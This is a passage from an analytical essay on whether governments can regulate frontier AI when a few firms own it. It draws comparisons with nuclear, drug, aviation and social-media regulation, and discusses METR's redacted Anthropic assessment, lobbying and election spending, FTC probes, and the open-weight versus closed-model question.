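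The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official account mentions Xi's call for human control but no military agreement (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Even if both sides meant to keep such an agreement, neither can check whether the other is complying, because the software that runs a weapon is a closely guarded secret.

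Nothing the United States and China have agreed so far requires either country to declare its chips or admit inspectors. The closest nuclear precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It controlled no weapons, but the two governments finished the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

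Eisenhower offered other countries nuclear technology in exchange for inspection. The United States is using its control over chips to slow China down, and has not offered to sell it more chips in exchange for inspection. Such an offer might already be losing its appeal. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, while it tries to develop its own. He thinks China is many years behind. If so, the United States still has something to trade, but its value will fall as Chinese chips improve.

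## Whether control works when a few firms own the technology

When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons, each government owned its bombs and the plants that made material for them. The American government owns no frontier model, so if it promises China that it will limit AI, it has to make a handful of companies comply. The table compares who owned each technology and how control came about. The last column gives the number of years from a technology's first practical use to the first binding law on its safety.

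| Case | Owner | Holder of the evidence | What prompted the rules | Veto point | Years to binding law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors (US) | Utilities | Government laboratories, manufacturers, utilities | The wish to let private firms build | Licences, courts, state laws | None (the 1954 act came before the first full-scale plant) |
| Genetic engineering (US) | Universities, mostly on federal grants | Scientists, who published it | The scientists' own alarm | Grant rules, a city council | 4 (1973 to 1977) |
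| Medicines (US) | Private firms | Private firms, which now have to submit it | A poisonous medicine | FDA approval | Centuries (proof of safety from 1938) |
| Airliners (US) | Private firms | Manufacturers, crash investigators | Crashes, and an industry that wanted passengers' trust | FAA certificates | 12 (1914 to 1926) |
| Nuclear material worldwide | Mostly governments | Governments, later inspectors too | Fear of more nuclear states | None over a great power | 25 (1945 to 1970) |
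| Social media | A few private firms | Those firms, and employees who leaked it | Hate speech, later harm to children | National laws, courts | 13 (2004 to 2017) |
| Frontier AI | A few private firms | Those firms, and assessors they invite | The success of ChatGPT | EU orders, White House pressure | 1 to 3 (from 2022) |

Governments controlled medicines and airliners despite private ownership. In the 1920s the aviation industry even asked for rules, because few people would buy tickets if they thought flying was unsafe.

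Lawmakers have not been especially slow with AI either. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by August 2023 China required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and California passed SB 53, a law on frontier models, in 2025.

But SB 53 is weak. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they can release whatever they like, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. The European act is stronger. It lets the European Commission demand evidence, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Still, a withdrawal order covers only Europe, so the developer could keep training and using the model in Texas.

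### The sceptics' argument

Sceptics say weak laws are what we should expect when a few companies own a technology. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To control a technology, a government needs people who understand it, evidence of its dangers, enough independence to resist its owners' money, and time to act before it changes.
2. A few companies employ most of the people who understand frontier AI, and they decide who sees the evidence.
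3. Those companies can afford to block or shape any law that would bind them.
4. They improve their models faster than legislatures can write rules.
5. Governments therefore cannot control frontier AI as they controlled nuclear power.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, describes how power moved from public to private hands in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. In 2014 academic institutions released most machine-learning models. In 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. By then about 70% of new AI PhDs were entering industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

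Concentrated ownership affects who can testify. The witnesses who did the most damage to the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) case at the emergency cooling hearing worked in government laboratories. Most people with comparable knowledge of frontier AI work for the companies, and they risk their careers and their shares by speaking against their employers.

Chesterman concludes that the more able an organisation is to regulate AI, the less interested it tends to be in doing so. He adds that when big companies ask for regulation, they are partly hoping for friendly rules that raise their rivals' costs.

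Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, thinks AI companies are trying to do that. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, accuses their executives of engineering "a slow-motion panic" that makes them look like the only people qualified to handle the danger. He notes that while Anthropic's employees were warning of human extinction, the company was preparing to sell shares at a multi-trillion-dollar valuation, and nobody considered cancelling the sale. The mood reminded him of the 2008 bank bailouts, when people who asked questions were told there was no time to answer them.

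Stoller's account of the motives is too simple. One of the warnings came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which was unlikely to help a share sale. But Stoller is right that the companies want to write the rules. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to a Politico report quoted by Merchant (2026) in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. Unlike reactor licensing, the draft would require the government to prove that a model is dangerous, using evidence that the company holds.

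In September a coalition of twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate to let the government set mandatory standards. They wrote in a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that voluntary transparency would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow".

However, Stoller does not accept the sceptics' final step. He thinks that AI may be dangerous, perhaps even to human existence, but that governments could manage it by applying ordinary negligence and fraud law to the powerful people who build it. He doubts that the government is willing to do this, whereas the numbered argument is about whether it can.

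### What METR could see

METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best available test of how much outsiders can learn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes measurements from different stages of training, the compute each stage used, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

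Readers saw much less, because Anthropic could remove anything not already public under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could say that something was missing and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the missing evidence was hard to describe without revealing it.

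Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI research from getting faster. A legislator deciding how urgently to act would want that part more than almost any other.

Even so, METR's access corrected the public record. In August, Anthropic had reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of that report called a speed-up of more than 2 times plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was just about defensible, but it would have misled most readers.

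In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of the previous report in May, when it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

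So a few outsiders understood the evidence well enough to catch the company's mistakes. Expertise seems to be a smaller obstacle than access, and METR's access depended on an invitation. The verdict on the July models also came sixteen weeks after the date it referred to, and by then Anthropic had newer models.

Anthropic's fear of helping competitors is a reason to withhold evidence from the public, but not from a regulator. Drug companies give their manufacturing secrets to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and reactor designers give theirs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Both agencies keep such material confidential and can still reject an application based on what it shows. Congress could also demand the missing pages now, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic.

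### Lobbyists and elections

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much. These figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. By the second quarter, Anthropic alone was spending more than the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). AI companies' spending jumped again in the third quarter as the prospect of regulation grew, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

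These sums are small compared with total federal lobbying, which was $5.33 billion in 2025 according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. At their rate in the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together would spend about $11.5 million in a year, or 0.2% of the 2025 total. The older technology companies spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter alone, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in the first quarter for eleven technology companies and their trade associations.

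Election spending is larger and more aggressive. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. The biggest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, gets much of its money from an OpenAI executive and from investors in the company. It aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them, according to Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival network, Public First, which favours more regulation.

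The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which tracked them for The Intercept (totals relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in the New York legislature. He lost, and said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to the issue of AI.

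The networks then became more cautious. They put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, including their biggest bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Money therefore does not reliably buy elections for AI companies, especially when they disagree with each other and voters distrust them. But opponents can block a law without winning many elections if they make enough legislators hesitate, and an ambitious politician may remember what happened to Bores. The companies could also spend far more. By Stoller's figures, OpenAI lost $26 billion in 2025, about 500 times what both networks spent in the primaries.

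Government AI bodies have worryingly small budgets. Congress first funded the AI testing centre now called CAISI in 2024, with up to $10 million, less than half of what the super PACs spent on Bores's race. Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year. The NRC has roughly $950 million, mostly from fees on the companies it regulates, including more than $5 million a year for each reactor. Congress could fund an AI regulator the same way. The fees would be trivial for companies this size, and the regulator would not have to ask for a new budget each time the models improved.

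### Eighteen months at double speed

Chesterman borrows a dilemma from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. A new technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive.

METR's estimate suggests there may be little time between those stages for AI. METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect eighteen months after it passed. At double the earlier rate, the models would improve as much in those eighteen months as they previously would have in three years. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, which would change the three years to about two or four and a half.

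The estimate depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main analysis of test scores gave a rate 1.9 times the old one, but other calculation methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from other developers, the result was 1.4 times.

Faster work also does not lead directly to faster progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their jobs, according to Brinsa. But an experiment that takes an hour to write may still have to wait for chips, and researchers may learn nothing from it. However, METR guesses that by October AI was causing about 80% of the acceleration. If so, better models could push the rate up again.

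Congress does not have to pass a new law for every AI model. Regulators still apply the loose "adequate protection" standard from 1954 to reactors that nobody had imagined then. Congress would have to delegate more explicitly today, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

A licensing law also makes companies wait for the regulator. Since 1962, a drug company has had to wait for approval even when the FDA is late. If an AI law worked the same way, a developer could not go ahead without approval, at least for models it declared and the law covered. Under fines and voluntary tests, the developer can go ahead and the regulator has to catch up. The speed of AI development is therefore a strong reason to pass a licensing law early and a weaker reason to think it would fail.

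### The social media precedent

Of these cases, social media is the most like advanced AI in ownership. A few private companies run services for billions of people, change the software constantly and keep most of the evidence about the services' effects. In 1996, before any of today's large platforms existed, Congress passed Section 230, a law under which websites are generally not liable for what their users post.

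Facebook opened in 2004. In 2017, when it had two billion users, Germany passed the first major law on how such platforms handle illegal posts. The law required platforms to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint or risk fines of up to €50 million. The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, made the largest platforms assess their risks, pay for independent audits and open data to researchers. In December 2025 the European Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under this act. That month Australia began requiring platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts.

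The United States did much less. By 2025 Congress had acted only on narrow subjects, such as intimate images posted without consent. The public learned what Meta's researchers had found about Instagram and teenage girls because an employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents in 2021.

Courts have produced mixed results. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that Meta was not an illegal monopoly, five years after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued it. The sceptics have this kind of delay in mind, because TikTok had transformed the market in the meantime. But in March 2026 a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. The next day a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case about a young woman's addiction to their apps. Her lawyers blamed the design of the apps instead of the posts, which let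 them avoid Section 230. Meta said it would appeal against both verdicts.

American politicians moved much faster when they saw a threat from China. In April 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law nine months later. President Trump then postponed enforcement for a year while he arranged a deal.

This history supports the sceptics on timing, since a generation of children grew up before the first verdicts, but it doesn't support their claim that governments cannot control such companies. Germany, Australia and the US Congress all took steps that the platforms had fought hard to prevent. American courts might have acted much sooner without Section 230. The most useful lesson for AI may be to avoid giving the industry similar protection early on.

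### When two companies sold most of the reactors

The nuclear industry was also highly concentrated. Utilities owned the plants but bought the reactors from a few manufacturers. Two of these, General Electric and Westinghouse, designed more than four-fifths of the reactors now running in the United States. In the mid-1960s both companies sold complete plants at fixed prices and took heavy losses to get the market started.

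In December 1960, General Electric and Westinghouse pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of electrical equipment in secret meetings with their competitors, and some of their executives went to jail early the next year. The government could still control their reactors through licensing, so market power alone does not make a company impossible to regulate.

But one episode shows how much it can weaken a regulator. In September 1972 Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, proposed that the agency discourage a type of containment that both companies sold, which was smaller and cheaper than the usual kind because it used water or ice to condense the steam from an accident. Hanauer thought the savings did not justify the safety disadvantages. Joseph Hendrie, a senior AEC official, found the idea attractive but answered that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power", because so many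 existing and planned plants used the design. The agency went on approving it. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 had General Electric containments of this general type.

Hendrie could not refuse one company's design without threatening much of the industry. The aviation regulator had the same problem with Boeing, and an AI regulator would have it if hospitals, banks and the armed forces all came to depend on the same two or three models. That is a good reason to set conditions before this happens, and to require important customers to keep a second supplier so that they could keep operating if one model were shut down.

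Concentration also reduces the number of companies to inspect. The FDA has to inspect thousands of factories around the world, whereas an American AI regulator could cover most of the country's frontier development by watching about half a dozen companies. METR needed only the equivalent of two and a half people to learn what it did. If the government put fifty examiners in each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, it would need 300, or about a tenth of the NRC's workforce. Finding that many qualified people would be hard when the companies pay so well, but it would be far easier than finding enough to inspect every business that uses AI.

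### What governments can already use

AI companies depend on governments more than their wealth suggests. They need permits and grid connections for data centers, and the Commerce Department decides which countries can buy Nvidia's best chips.

Governments are also large customers. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a risk to military supply chains after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California sided with the company in an early ruling. The dispute showed that the government has plenty of leverage over a frontier developer, though here it used that leverage to try to remove restrictions.

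Existing consumer law reaches these companies too. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models.

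Unlike METR, the FTC can investigate a company without its consent, and the company cannot redact what it would rather keep private. But the agency is relying on a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can act if a company misled customers about its safeguards but may struggle if the company was honest about taking a terrible risk. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, and it has no power to require approval before training or release. The FTC is also less independent than it was, because President Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

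Private lawsuits have already cost the industry a lot of money. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, counts 142 American cases over the use of copyrighted works to train AI. He is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight of them, so he has an interest in their success. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, over pirated books. Courts can also force companies to hand over internal documents, which would help uncover hidden evidence. But somebody normally has to suffer harm before a negligence case can begin, and compensation would mean little after a catastrophe.

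The federal government is meanwhile trying to take some of these tools away from the states. President Trump's order of December 2025 gave the attorney general broad authority to sue states over their AI laws and told regulators to withhold broadband money from states that kept them, according to vanden Heuvel and Nichols (2026), in *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity*. They quote Zephyr Teachout, a scholar of monopoly power, who says people will be "crushed" if Washington blocks local power and wants Congress to leave states free to use liability and antitrust law. State power matters because a state can sometimes refuse what Washington is promoting, as California's nuclear law shows.

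So the sceptics' conclusion is too strong. American officials could compel evidence, withhold chips and contracts, and fund a regulator through fees. They have done little of this for safety, partly because many of them want American companies to win a race with China. An election or an accident could change that, but without the political will to act, the public can be just as exposed as if officials had no power.

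### Too concentrated, or too dispersed?

Critics of the nuclear analogy seem to contradict each other about whether AI is too concentrated or too dispersed to control. The AI Now Institute sees a few companies with "asymmetric control over information" that also control the infrastructure everyone else needs. Klyman and Piliero call the industry decentralised, with tens of firms and countries developing AI. They count 51 notable models that companies built in 2023 and two that governments built.

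Either critic could cite the figure of 51 private models, which is high for a treaty and very low for an economy. More importantly, the critics have different stages of a model's life in mind. Only a few organisations can train the most capable models, so a government can find and inspect those organisations during training. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no government can recall the copies.

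Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, which are models whose weights have been published. Running a large one takes much less equipment than training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, just enough memory to run the model. A customer can rent such a server for a few tens of dollars an hour, and inspectors looking for big data centers would not notice it.

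AI Now's complaint therefore applies to the newest closed models, and the remedies are licences, examiners and strong antitrust law. Klyman and Piliero's complaint applies to open-weight models, which they noted were often just one generation behind the best. Once a model's weights are published, a government has to rely on defences such as fixing software flaws before attackers find them and making laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA. It can also punish people it catches misusing the model.

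The two stages are connected because open-weight models can usually do later what closed models can do today. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. If inspectors found in January that a closed model could design a dangerous virus, hospitals, laboratories and security agencies would have until about April to prepare for an open-weight version. Without inspectors, they might get no warning. A law with an eighteen-month delay would take effect after open-weight models had had time to catch up several times.

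A US regulator could also require approval before a developer releases the weights of a very capable model. The rule would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so American businesses could end up downloading Chinese models while American developers waited for permission. An agreement with China about which models are too dangerous to publish would be more useful than the American rule alone. The two governments could verify it without inspecting each other's chips, because anyone can see when a company publishes a model.

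Chesterman suggests that the world could either include technology companies in negotiations or make them smaller. Breaking them up would weaken their political influence, as critics of monopoly want, but it would also give inspectors more companies to watch and add competitors to a race that is already hard to slow. Open-weight models involve the same tradeoff, because they prevent a few companies from controlling everyone's access to AI but also prevent governments from controlling what people do with it. Someone who fears corporate power more than a catastrophe will reasonably want more open-weight models, at least until a published model could help a small group kill a great many people.
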